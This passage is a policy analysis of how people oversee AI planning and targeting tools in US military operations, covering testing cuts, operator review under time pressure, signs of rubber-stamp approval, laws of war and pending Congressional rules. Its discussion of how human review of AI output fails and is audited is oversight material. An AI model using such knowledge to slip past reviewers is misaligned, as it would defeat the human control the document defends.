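Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the case for speed more bluntly in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk" (Military Times, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026). In other words, the Pentagon should risk buying some things that don't work so that troops get the ones that do sooner. This makes sense for a tool whose faults show up quickly and do little harm. But when a planning tool leaves out the best option, people may never notice, so the risk passes to the operators without anyone knowing.

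Testers are under the most pressure when a model is updated. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), the department's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release, and a board may waive testing rules that are not in statute. Thirty days could be enough for a serious retest. Testers could run 3,000 automated trials at 100 a day. Twenty operators could make 240 one-hour decisions in under two working days, although more operators would be better because decisions by the same person are not fully independent. Writing scenarios, finding assessors and copying the network take far longer, but a standing team could do all of that before the new model exists.

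The Pentagon has been shrinking the teams that could do this testing. Its Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, independently judges whether new systems work. Hegseth ordered deep cuts there in May 2025, saying a review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed fielding (Military Times, *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader*, 2025). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for the US Congress, lists 89 authorised civilian posts before the order, 30 just after it and 45 in January 2026. Military Times gives the starting figure as 126. The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025.

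Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing. But posts in the four areas that cover air, naval, land and space systems fell from 62 to 28, so each post now covers about six programmes instead of four. Staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, some outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving systems with undocumented faults. GAO's audit did not confirm any case of this. Military Times also reports that the office oversees only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route to fielding, and that the office's staff fear the armed services could use that route to avoid tests.

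The office has also moved its annual reports behind a military login, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said adversaries could use AI to assemble a profile of American weaknesses from the reports. That worry is more reasonable for new reports than for old ones, which anyone could have copied for years. Restricting access also makes it harder for legislators, allies and taxpayers to find out whether a tool has passed its tests.

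The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, issues guidance on testing AI but has been short of staff. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that its Responsible AI Division had filled three of ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. In autumn 2026 the department renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's website names only two leaders and that spokespeople would not confirm who directs the Maven programme. This matters because a unit that finds a fault in Maven needs to know who can order a retest.

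A Senate draft of the annual defence bill would give the operational test office new duties on military AI, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funds by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

Testers can work faster without testing less. In a separate review of Pentagon test policy, GAO recommended involving testers from the planning stage and testing in repeated rounds, partly on digital twins (detailed computer copies of a system). Jin and Kapusta (2025), from the department and the research organisation MITRE, propose that developers back each claim about a tool with evidence, so that it can reach users quickly without critical risks being overlooked. This could save much of the work after an update, since testers would need to recheck only the claims it affects.

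The diversion tool could also run in the background for a month while the air battle managers work as usual without seeing its plans. Assessors would then compare its options with the managers' orders. The trial would not show how people react to the tool, but it would test the software on real, untidy data before any pilot's safety depended on it.

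## Overseeing the tool during operations

Even a well-tested tool will sometimes show a bad option, so someone has to check its output before anyone acts on it. For the eight fighters, the reviewer is the air battle manager. For a strike, it might be a commander advised by a lawyer. Approval is a real check only if the reviewer can refuse and has a fair chance of noticing a reason to refuse.

The best-known refusal of this kind predates these tools by decades. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* recounts how the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, declined to report the alert as a confirmed strike. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. The system had mistaken sunlight on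 clouds for launches.

Petrov knew enough to doubt the alert, and he had his own idea, independent of the warning system, of what an attack would look like. But he had to break protocol to act on that doubt, and he later said "they were lucky" he was on shift. An air battle manager should be able to reject every plan on the screen without breaking a rule.

Besides that authority, a reviewer needs information that the tool did not supply, and enough time to read the options and make a call or two to check them before the deadline. A pilot reading a fuel gauge over the radio is an independent source, but a second screen fed by the same data link is not. Under a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, commanders using lethal force would have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The bill's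 text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), limits this duty to five years. A non-AI source can still be wrong, as the outdated database entry for the school in Minab was.

Competence matters because only people who know the subject can spot some errors, such as assigning a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target under cloud. The reviewer also has to know what the tool left out, including rejected plans, missing data and any kind of action it cannot propose. Otherwise, even an expert with plenty of time can only pick the best of the options shown.

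### From alert to decision

The fighters leave very little time for any of this. Suppose that the three with the most fuel have 48, 49 and 50 minutes left. The larger base is 35 minutes away and every aircraft must keep a ten-minute reserve, so plan B, as drawn up, is available for only three minutes after the alert. The fighter with 25 minutes has no spare time at all, because it needs 15 to reach the nearest airfield and ten in reserve. A workable review might go like this:

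1. At the alert, the manager turns the fighter with the least fuel towards the nearest airfield. Plans A and B both send it there, and it can't wait for a review.
2. During the first minute, the manager confirms that the screen shows eight aircraft and asks two pilots to read out their fuel. Three assistants call the nearest airfield, the larger base and the tanker's crew.
3. During the second minute, the manager reads the three plans and compares them with the one already in mind. If that one is missing, the manager looks it up among the rejected plans.
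4. Before the third minute ends, the manager orders a plan, changes it or refuses them all.

Pausing to ask a question makes sense if the answer could change the choice and will arrive before the deadline. If reports disagree about the larger base's runway, the manager can delay the decision about three fighters for a minute and still send the other five to land.

The manager should escalate to a senior officer when the choice depends on a risk that the commander has not accepted, such as using an airfield close to a hostile border. The senior officer may not answer within three minutes, so the unit needs a default that the commander approved beforehand. For the diversion, the default could be to land everyone at the nearest open airfield. For a strike, it should be not to fire unless the senior officer approves.

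The manager should stop using the tool when a fault could affect every option. A wrong runway record needs only a correction and a new set of plans. But if the screen shows the wrong number of aircraft, or fuel levels that don't match the pilots' readings, nobody knows what else is wrong, and the manager should plan by hand until someone finds the cause.

### Fifty hours of checking for one hour of output

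That review took four people three minutes for one problem with three options. The Department of War reports that in the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. At 30 seconds per solution, one reviewer would need more than 50 hours to check one tool's output.

Nobody proposes to read all 6,000. The question is which checks to give up, and each of the usual remedies gives up something different:

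| Remedy | Checking time per hour of output | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic filter that rejects 90% of options | 5 hours | Faults that no rule covers, and good options rejected by mistake |
| A list of three options per problem | 30 minutes | The other 5,940 options and the ranking that removed them |
| A random sample of 5% | 2.5 hours | The other 95%, including most of the bad options |
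| Fifty reviewers | 50 hours of work, finished in one | Errors in data that all fifty rely on |
| At least three minutes of review per problem | 1 hour | Whether anyone reads the options during that time |

Filters are the easiest remedy and should come first, since a program compares fuel with distance more reliably than a tired officer does. But a filter can reject the infrared weapon only if someone has written a rule about cloud and the tool is receiving weather data.

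Only the short list leaves one reviewer time to spare within the hour. With 20 problems, the reviewer has three minutes for each and spends half of that reading the three options. The drawback is that the ranking largely determines the decision.

Sampling measures the tool's quality and can reveal a problem, but it is unlikely to stop any particular bad order. If 1% of the 6,000 options are bad, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, but on average it will include only three of the 60 bad options.

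Adding reviewers helps less than one might expect, because they can all miss the same bad options. Suppose that each reviewer catches 80% of bad options. If their misses were independent, two reviewers would together miss only 4%. But if 10% of the bad options look sound on the screen because the data behind them are wrong, both reviewers will miss those, and together they will miss about 11%. It helps more to give the second reviewer a different source or question. In British targeting, according to War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, a legal adviser considers whether a strike could be lawful, while a policy adviser considers whether it is a good idea.

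A minimum review time prevents instant approval, but it also creates queues. If 30 problems arrive in an hour and each takes three minutes, ten are still waiting at the end, and the last of them will wait about half an hour, which is too long for a fighter with 25 minutes of fuel. The rule needs an exception for emergencies, and someone has to watch how often operators use it.

The same War on the Rocks article proposes strengthening the review with an AI "live red team" that tests each targeting recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. This could work well for catching points that a hurried reviewer forgets, such as an ally's objections. However, the article reports no trial of the idea, and it concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. A checker that relies on the same database as the targeting tool will also repeat the database's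 errors.

A unit can also review some tasks more closely than others. MeriTalk (2026) reports that Army Cyber Command considers, for each task, whether one of its new AI agents can do it alone or a human should check the result. People still check all the agents' work, but the command plans to relax this gradually as the agents prove reliable. This approach is sensible for frequent tasks whose errors soon show. It is harder to justify for rare decisions, because ten successes are weak evidence that the next decision will be right.

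### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told a congressional hearing that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The hearing page, Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses:

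- Anna Mysyshyn, Institute for Innovative Governance
- Amanda Klasing, Amnesty International USA
- Joe Chapa, University of Massachusetts Boston
- Steven Feldstein, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
- Deborah Brown, Human Rights Watch

None of them spoke for the Pentagon, but its leaders had already given their answer several times that year. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign against Iran, wrote in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. In the spring, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions" (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*).

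Hegseth and the witnesses could both be right, because he was describing who gives the order and they were asking whether that person is in a position to refuse it. A commander who approves 200 targets a day has formally made 200 decisions, but the commander's control over each one depends on the time, information and knowledge available for it. The Pentagon could support its answer with figures its systems probably record, such as how often reviewers refuse an option and how long each review takes.

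The official answer also describes only current practice. Bloomberg's *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* reports that the department revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The new text says that humans now initiate actions, but it also describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". When an action needs approval, an overloaded reviewer delays it, but if the reviewer only monitors, the action goes ahead unless the reviewer stops it in time.

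### Does speed give people more time to think?

Supporters of these tools argue that faster drafting leaves more time for judgement. Retired General Joseph Votel, who led US forces in the Middle East, says in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (Schogol, 2026) that his headquarters used to leave a lot of information unused because it had too few analysts to process it. A reviewer who sees that information could make a better decision as well as a quicker one.

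Critics expect headquarters to fill the time a tool saves with more tasks. Suppose a staff takes 19 minutes to draft options and five to choose among them, so each task takes 24 minutes. A tool cuts the drafting to one minute. If the number of tasks stays the same, the staff has 23 minutes to choose. If the number quadruples, the staff has six minutes per task, which leaves five for choosing, the same as before the tool. With five times as many tasks, it has only 3.8 minutes to choose.

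The Air Force's MASH experiment suggests that a fivefold rise is realistic. Captain Adam Sochia's team completed five or six taskings in the time it had needed for one. In a statement quoted by DefenseScoop, he described the benefit as the ability to complete additional taskings, not as more time for each. The experiment was meant to show what the tools could do, so it is weak evidence about how a headquarters would behave. Stronger evidence comes from the revised targeting doctrine, under which AI is expected to "increase the tempo of operations". Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco favour wider use of these tools, but the risks they list include less cross-checking and pressure to cut the time or people for complex judgements.

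Even careful commanders have a reason to apply that pressure. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), accepts that AI gives a military an advantage if it lets the military observe, decide and act faster than its adversary. A commander who spends the saved minutes thinking gives up part of that advantage.

How the tool's speed gets used depends on who sets the deadline. In the diversion, the fighters' fuel sets it. A staff that needed 19 minutes to draft options would miss the three-minute window for plan B, so the tool gives the manager a choice. A headquarters that sets its own daily number of targets can use the same speed to double that number. A commander who wants the time saved to go to thinking has to protect it, for instance by limiting how many decisions each reviewer makes in an hour.

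Figures from the war with Iran show the pace of targeting but not how long anyone spent on each decision. The War on the Rocks article on targeting calculates that a thousand strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each. In a sworn statement, the Pentagon's chief AI officer gave a figure of 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or about 173 seconds each. Both calculations assume that one reviewer handles every target in turn. At the faster rate, ten teams working in parallel would have had over 14 minutes per target, and planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war. However, strikes tend to come in bursts, so the averages may also overstate the time available.

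### Smaller staffs and lost skills

*The Machine Staff*, an article in War on the Rocks, argues that a headquarters can manage with fewer people if software does most of the drafting. A smaller staff needs less equipment and gives off fewer radio signals, so it is harder for an enemy's drones and long-range weapons to find. The article recommends cutting mainly the people who produce information, such as those who collect data and assemble briefings, and keeping those with the experience to challenge it. It proposes trying this at one headquarters first.

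The article warns that officers may trust polished work that they did not build and cannot easily check, and that a staff that always plans with the tool may be unable to plan when the network fails or the data are bad. Better models could make checking harder, because weak assumptions can be hard to spot in a fluent argument. An adversary could exploit this without tampering with the software, by setting out decoys and sending false signals. A headquarters with too few analysts would then quickly process the false information as if it were real.

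Cutting spare people also makes a staff fragile. Suppose a headquarters needs five specialities, and each officer is unavailable 10% of the time because of sleep, injury or a broken communications link. With one officer for each speciality, all five are covered only 59% of the time. With two for each, the figure is 95%. Software can fill some of the gaps, but not if the broken link has cut it off too.

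The article recommends keeping the experienced people, but officers usually gain that experience by doing the routine work that it proposes automating. A headquarters that cuts its junior posts today could have nobody in ten years who can challenge the tool. To avoid this, it would have to keep some junior officers drafting by hand, even though the software is faster.

There is still little evidence on how quickly the skill fades. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) cites new research suggesting that people who rely on AI for a task can become worse at doing it themselves. Admiral Pierre Vandier, a senior NATO commander, makes a milder claim in the article, that people who use AI more use their brains "in a different way". An officer who drafts less, for example, might become better at questioning drafts. An air force could measure how quickly the skill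 fades by timing and scoring the same crews without the tool every few months.

Experts also disagree about whether the software is ready to replace much of a staff. Defense One (2025) describes tests with several AI models in which a design that kept people in the loop and gave the commander a menu of options did better than the alternatives. Military Strategy Magazine, drawing on recent experiments at the US Army War College, expresses doubt that language models alone are suitable for operational and strategic planning in the near term. Neither shows how many people an air battle manager's team needs.

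### When the tool or the network fails

While the tool still works, a unit has to prepare a way to carry on without it. For the diversion, the unit needs a locally stored list of airfields with their runway lengths and radio frequencies, and a board on which someone updates each aircraft's fuel every few minutes. The crew should also practise having the tool switched off without warning at a busy time.

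The hardest part of working without the tool is the drop in capacity. A team that handles 20 problems an hour with the tool, but needs 19 minutes to draft options by hand, can handle only about three an hour without it. The fallback plan therefore has to state which problems come first, which ones another unit takes over and which ones follow a simple standing rule. Otherwise the operators will have good reason to keep using a tool they no longer trust.

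Some failures start with the supplier. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Silicon Valley can't own the Pentagon's kill switch* argues that the government needs contractual and technical authority to stop mission-critical AI, freeze an approved version, return to an earlier one and keep operating if the relationship with the supplier breaks down. This concern is practical because the Maven Smart System used Anthropic's Claude during the war with Iran, and by May 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic were in a legal dispute over limits on the technology's use.

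Returning to an earlier version fixes a fault caused by a bad update, but not one caused by a bad airfield database or a dead feed. The unit should therefore find the cause before switching the tool back on, and someone other than the operator struggling with the backlog should decide when to do so.

### Signs that review has become a formality

An Israeli intelligence officer gave a blunt description of failed oversight in Gaza, quoted by Roth, in *AI weapons systems are already here*. The officer spent about 20 seconds on each target that an AI system had selected, handled dozens a day, and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". It is one anonymous account, but it shows what a supervisor might look for in a tool's records:

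| Sign | Harmless explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Operators accept nearly every option | The tool is nearly always right | Plant errors in exercises and count how many they catch |
| Approval comes sooner than anyone could read the options | The operator helped to draft the plan or heard it by radio | Ask the operator to name the plan's main assumption |
| Acceptance stays the same while a data feed is down | The feed did not affect those options | Check the orders against the true data |
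| Nobody opens the list of rejected plans | The plans on the screen were good enough | Have assessors compare the rejected plans with the chosen ones |
| Refusals stop after a superior criticises one | The refusal was a mistake, and people learned from it | Ask operators in private |

Reading time gives supervisors a rough threshold for spotting approvals made without reading every option. Three options of 100 words each take about 75 seconds to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. An operator who approves one after 12 seconds has not read them all on the screen, though an experienced operator may have recognised the right plan at a glance. The supervisor should worry if most approvals in a unit are that quick, including those for difficult cases.

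A high acceptance rate does not by itself show that operators are reviewing the tool's recommendations carefully. Suppose that 3% of the recommendations are bad. A perfect reviewer would accept 97%, and someone who never looks would accept 100%. A reviewer who catches two-thirds of the bad recommendations and refuses no good ones would accept 98%, but so would one who refuses 2% at random and catches only one bad recommendation in fifty. A low rate is no better as evidence, because it may mean that the tool is poor or that the operators reject good advice.

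Planted errors can be used safely in an exercise to tell the two reviewers apart. During real operations, a planted option could become a real order, so the software would have to reveal that the option is false as soon as the operator accepts it, and block the order. Even then, an operator whose fighters are low on fuel shouldn't have to spend time on a fake plan.

*AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) recommends after-action reports on where AI choices worked or failed, and independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. The boards would miss bad approvals that happened to end well. If the manager approves plan C without checking the tanker's position, and the tanker is where the map showed it, all eight fighters refuel safely and there is no failure to investigate.

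## Meeting the legal rules and establishing responsibility

A person who approves an option has legal as well as professional duties. International humanitarian law gives those who plan or order an attack three main duties: distinction, proportionality and precautions. They cannot hand these duties to software. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, states the rules most fully. The United States is not a party to it but accepts the basic rules as binding custom.

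Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and an attacker who doubts whether a school has a military use must presume that it has none. A set of options can help the operator apply these rules if it shows who last observed each proposed target, when, and whether any reports conflict. But it can also distract the operator from checking whether a target is lawful. If three options would hit the same building at different times with different weapons, the operator may compare the times and weapons without questioning the label "military facility" that all three share.

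Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law gives no formula for comparing the two, so somebody has to judge. An estimate of harm for each option helps, provided its assumptions are visible, but a list can lead the commander to compare the options with each other. If the estimates are 12, 20 and 35 civilian deaths, the first option looks moderate, although all three may be unlawful. The commander has to weigh the 12 deaths against the military advantage expected from that attack alone.

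The duty of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, attackers must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. An option set is most useful here, because it can show a commander a less harmful alternative that nobody on the staff had thought of. But if the software ranks options by speed and drops one that takes two hours longer and endangers nobody, the commander never learns that it was feasible. A simple remedy is to require the set to always include the feasible option with the lowest expected civilian harm.

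Some duties apply even when nobody is attacking. Under the Protocol, armed forces must, as far as feasible, avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. If the nearest airfield for the eight fighters is a civilian airport beside a town, plan A makes part of that airport a lawful target. A pilot with 25 minutes of fuel may have no alternative, but the air battle manager can move the aircraft on once they have refuelled. A tool that checks only fuel and parking will not flag this problem.

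### Command responsibility

Commanders answer for their own orders. They can also be criminally liable for war crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is the standard in the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a narrower test, which required the commander to have had information that gave some warning of the crimes.

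This doctrine applies to the people using the tool. It does not make a commander liable for the tool's errors, because software is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. If a unit's records show that operators approve strikes faster than anyone could read the proposals, and some of those strikes are criminal, a commander who received the records will struggle to claim ignorance.

Command responsibility, however, requires that a subordinate committed a crime, and most war crimes require intent or knowledge. An operator who honestly believed a false label on a screen has usually not committed one, so the commander has no subordinate's crime to answer for. The commander may still have failed in a personal duty, for example by allowing no time for verification.

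### Does the software need a legal review?

Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to check whether the use of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews new weapons under its own policy. Lawyers disagree about whether decision-support software counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare.

Those who think these tools don't need a weapons review can point out that nobody reviews maps, radios or spreadsheets this way. A weapons review is meant to find weapons that are unlawful in themselves, such as a missile that nobody can aim. A list of options injures no one, and whether an attack is lawful depends on the target, the weapon and the circumstances at the time.

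Klonowska (2022), however, argues that Article 36 covers AI decision-support systems. A tool that proposes targets can influence whom a force attacks as much as a missile's sensor does. If the tool regularly mistakes schools for barracks, lawyers who review one strike at a time may take months to notice the pattern, while a review before fielding could find it at once.

It makes sense to decide whether a tool needs a weapons review by looking at what it does. Software that assigns aircraft to airfields hardly needs one, but software that proposes targets, picks weapons or estimates civilian harm does. A state can review such a tool without settling what "means of warfare" covers. Updates are a harder problem, since a supplier may replace the model every month. A lawyer could reasonably ask for a new review when an update changes what the tool can propose or how it identifies things, and leave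 other updates to the testers.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main US policy in this area is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first published in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

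The directive covers autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that select and engage targets by themselves once activated. A bill before the U.S. Congress, S.4656, uses nearly the same definition. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. These may find possible targets, point them out to the operator and rank them by priority.

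A planning tool can do all of that and still fall outside the directive, because it is not part of a weapon. It sends text and maps to a screen, and a person then gives an order through another system. The directive could therefore cover a target-ranking program inside a missile launcher but not the same program on a headquarters laptop. The general law of war applies in both cases.

The legal distinction also does not depend on how much the person contributes. A tool still counts as one that only recommends even if the person approves every recommendation within seconds.

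In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said that extending the directive to planning tools would be a "big change". He contrasted the software with a traditional planning group, in which many specialists check one another. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, told the magazine that Congress needs to oversee these tools, but that the hard part would be loosening the restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves.

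The directive is also only a policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite it without Congress. It allows waivers of the senior review for urgent military need. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists a policy on these waivers among the notable provisions of the 2026 defence act.

### The drafts for the 2027 defence bill

Both chambers of Congress have drafted rules on military AI for the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets US defence policy. The two drafts differ in how they treat tools that make recommendations.

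Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's version of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* deals with such tools directly. It would make the department update its policies, including Directive 3000.09, for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions associated with the use of force. The updated policies would have to set requirements for approval, testing, human involvement, auditing and rapid rechecking after changes, in proportion to the risk. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes wording that names operational planning, target development and the matching of weapons to targets.

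That would clearly include a tool that proposes strikes. It might not include one that only diverts fighters to another airfield, since that is not a use of force. Agent Network has a much wider scope, so it would be hard to exclude.

Section 1501 of the House draft would set up a programme to report, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. It would cover development, testing, purchasing and fielding as well as operations, so a tester who found a fault before delivery could also report it. Section 1512, by contrast, would create a framework for deploying new AI models quickly.

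The Senate committee's draft concentrates on control over the use of force. It keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has never been clearly defined, according to Arms Control Today. The draft tries to make the phrase more specific by listing requirements for a system. Operators must be able to supervise the system, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if it fails. The system must also give them adequate monitoring data, record the data and logic behind target selection, and operate within the law and the rules of engagement.

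These requirements are more useful to a tester than the general phrase, because an evaluator can press the stop button and see what happens. But they fit a weapon better than an option tool, since a list on a screen doesn't need an emergency stop. The operator of an option tool needs time, independent information and a view of what the tool left out, and the requirements include none of these.

Under the draft, the Pentagon's operational test office would check that covered systems work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The draft would also create an incident repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Because it includes near misses, the repository would also cover careless approvals that happened to end well.

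The committee's draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) adds that it would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. But the committee also urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The Senate Armed Services Committee, in its summary of the bill, describes the review process as covering "autonomous weapon systems and AI capabilities", which leaves unclear how much planning software would count. The summary also calls for an assessment of how AI affects essential military skills, with a senior official in charge.

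Several rival bills preceded the Senate draft, which mostly follows one by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The draft also borrows substantially from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which concerns human judgement in the use of autonomous weapons. According to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026), Kelly's provision is meant to keep authority over lethal force with humans. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced another bill. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would also ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons, but the committee did not adopt that ban.

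Most of these bills base their rules on the weapon. A July 2026 House bill would instead require commanders to verify AI-generated target recommendations with a non-AI source, regardless of how the weapon works.

None of these provisions was law on 5 December 2026. The House passed its bill on 22 July. *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, gives the vote as 216 to 212, while MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gives it as 219 to 206. A week earlier, a motion to open debate on the Senate's version got only 50 of the 60 votes it needed. MeriTalk reports that the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, objected to the bill's cost and to the president's military actions involving Iran.

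Staff from the two committees have since been negotiating a compromise. Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats to present proposal to end Iran war funding* (2026) reports that the talks are in their final stages and that lawmakers may attach the bill to a stopgap funding measure. Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026) reports that the Senate majority leader took the first procedural step towards such a package on 3 December and hoped to release the text that weekend.

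Funding for the Iran war was still in dispute. If Congress passes nothing by 3 January 2027, both bills expire, and the committees start again under Democratic leadership. Even if a compromise passes, it could leave out the House language on tools that make recommendations.

### What governments have promised each other

International commitments on military AI are mostly political, and those closest to binding law concern weapons. The broadest is the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in 2023, which more than fifty states have endorsed. It covers "military AI capabilities" in general, so it includes decision-support tools. It calls for legal reviews, for training, and for documentation that the state's own defence staff can audit. It is not legally binding, and China did not endorse it.

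The talks in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons concern only autonomous weapons, so they do not cover a tool that makes recommendations and leaves the attack to a person. Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a newsletter summarising several news reports, describes the outcome in November 2026. The 128 member countries agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The chair had proposed negotiating a legally binding protocol in that time, and nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules. The United States had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding text. Every decision needs consensus, so a single government can block the result.

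The United States and China have gone a little further in their public statements. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said more broadly that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

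China's account differs in that it describes a proposal about AI in general rather than a promise about military decisions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

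Bessent's two versions set different standards. One covers any military decision that uses AI, including the diversion of eight aircraft, while the other covers only major operations. Both are easy to meet, since an officer who approves everything without reading it is still "involved". The understanding may still be useful as a starting point for talks, but buyers cannot treat it as a test that an option tool has passed.

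### Who answers for which failure

Several people contribute to each choice, and they control different parts of it. A reasonable division would be:

| Who | Answers for | Usually does not answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Faults it knew or should have found, misleading displays, unannounced changes | False data supplied by the customer; uses outside the agreed limits |
| Tester | Poor tests, and limits left out of the report | Faults that no reasonable test would have revealed |
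| Operator | The checks that time and training allowed, and the order given | Errors that nothing on the screen or radio could reveal |
| Commander | Permitted uses, staffing, pace, accepted risks and the response to warnings | Misuse that subordinates hid and no reasonable check would have found |
| State | Every breach of the law by its armed forces, whoever made the mistake | Harm that occurred although everyone obeyed the law |

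Responsibility for the same accident can fall on different people, depending on what caused it. Suppose the manager orders plan C, but the tanker has left and a pilot has to eject. If the tanker's position was forty minutes old and the screen presented it as current, the developer designed a misleading display and the testers missed it. If the screen showed the position's age in red and the manager approved the plan without looking, the manager made the mistake. If the commander had given each manager thirty decisions an hour, the commander may deserve most of the blame.

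Critics argue that this division can leave nobody to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called the problem a "responsibility gap" in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. The argument assumes that people deserve blame only for what they could foresee and control. If a learning system recommends an attack that should never have happened and civilians die, the developer may have been unable to foresee the output, the operator may have been unable to see why it was wrong, and the commander may have relied on a tool that had passed its tests. Each of them would have acted reasonably. Human Rights Watch has warned of such accountability gaps for autonomous weapons. The gap may be harder to notice when a tool only recommends attacks, because a person still launches them.

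Supporters of existing law reply that people made every important decision, including whether to buy the tool, whether to trust its data and how fast to work. The state is responsible in any case. Under a 1907 Hague convention, which the United States joined, a state that violates the laws of land warfare is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. The United States has long argued in the Geneva talks that existing humanitarian law is adequate. The law has also never required that someone go to prison for every terrible mistake.

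A case without AI supports both sides. In May 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency. Their databases still listed the embassy at its old address. The United States paid $28 million to China for the building and $4.5 million to the victims and their families, so the state did answer for the error, as defenders of existing law would expect. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, but no individual faced criminal charges.

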